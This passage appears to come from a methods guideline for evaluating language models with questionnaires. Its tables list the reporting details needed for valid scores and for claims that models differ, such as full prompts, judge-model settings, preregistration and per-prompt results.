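| Every prompt in full, including the system prompt and items | Small changes can move the score | Checklist, template |
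| Whether items shared a context, and whether the model had memory | Earlier answers can influence later ones | Checklist |
| Temperature, other settings and number of repeats | They affect which answers appear and how much they vary | Checklist, template |
| Method of extracting answers | Probabilities and written answers can disagree | Checklist (as post-processing), review |
| For a judge model, its version, prompt and agreement with people | A judge can misread answers | Checklist, template |
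| Rules for retries and refusals | They decide which items count | Template |
| Share of unusable replies | A score may rest on only some of the items | Inferred |
| Keying of each item, with separate averages for forward- and reverse-keyed items | Readers can separate the trait from response bias | Inferred |
| Scores under both option orders and several instructions | One prompt can't show that a score is stable | Inferred |
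| Number of prompts, models and settings tried beforehand | The reported version may be the most favourable one | Template |
| Link to the preregistration, or a statement that there was none | Readers can distinguish a test from a search | Template |
| Code and raw replies | Other people can check the scoring | Checklist for code, template for both |
| Funding and free access to models | The researcher may have an interest in the result | Checklist |

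A claim that models differ needs everything in the first table and the following details.

| What to report | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest difference that counts | A tiny lead can be statistically significant | Template |
| The range of prompts and the weight of each | A lead can depend on how people use the models | Inferred |
| Every model tested, including any left out of the main comparison | Selecting models can create a false pattern | Template |
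| Every planned specification and its result | Readers can remove the ones they reject | Template |
| The aggregation rule and the date it was fixed | Different rules can give opposite conclusions | Template |
| Confirmation that all models received the same prompts during the same period, in random order | Model updates can look like differences between models | Inferred |
| Number of independent wordings, separate from the number of replies | Repeats can't replace new prompts | Inferred |
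| The lead under each prompt, and its standard error across prompts | The interaction between model and prompt determines how certain the lead is | Inferred |
| Directional consistency, and the result of rerunning each reversal | An average can hide prompts under which the other model leads | Inferred |
| Scores on only the items that all the models answered | Otherwise the models may have taken different tests | Inferred |
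| Evidence from behaviour outside the questionnaire | Stable questionnaire scores may not predict behaviour | Inferred |
| Confirmatory and exploratory results under separate headings, with any departures from the plan | Readers can tell which results the researcher predicted | Template |
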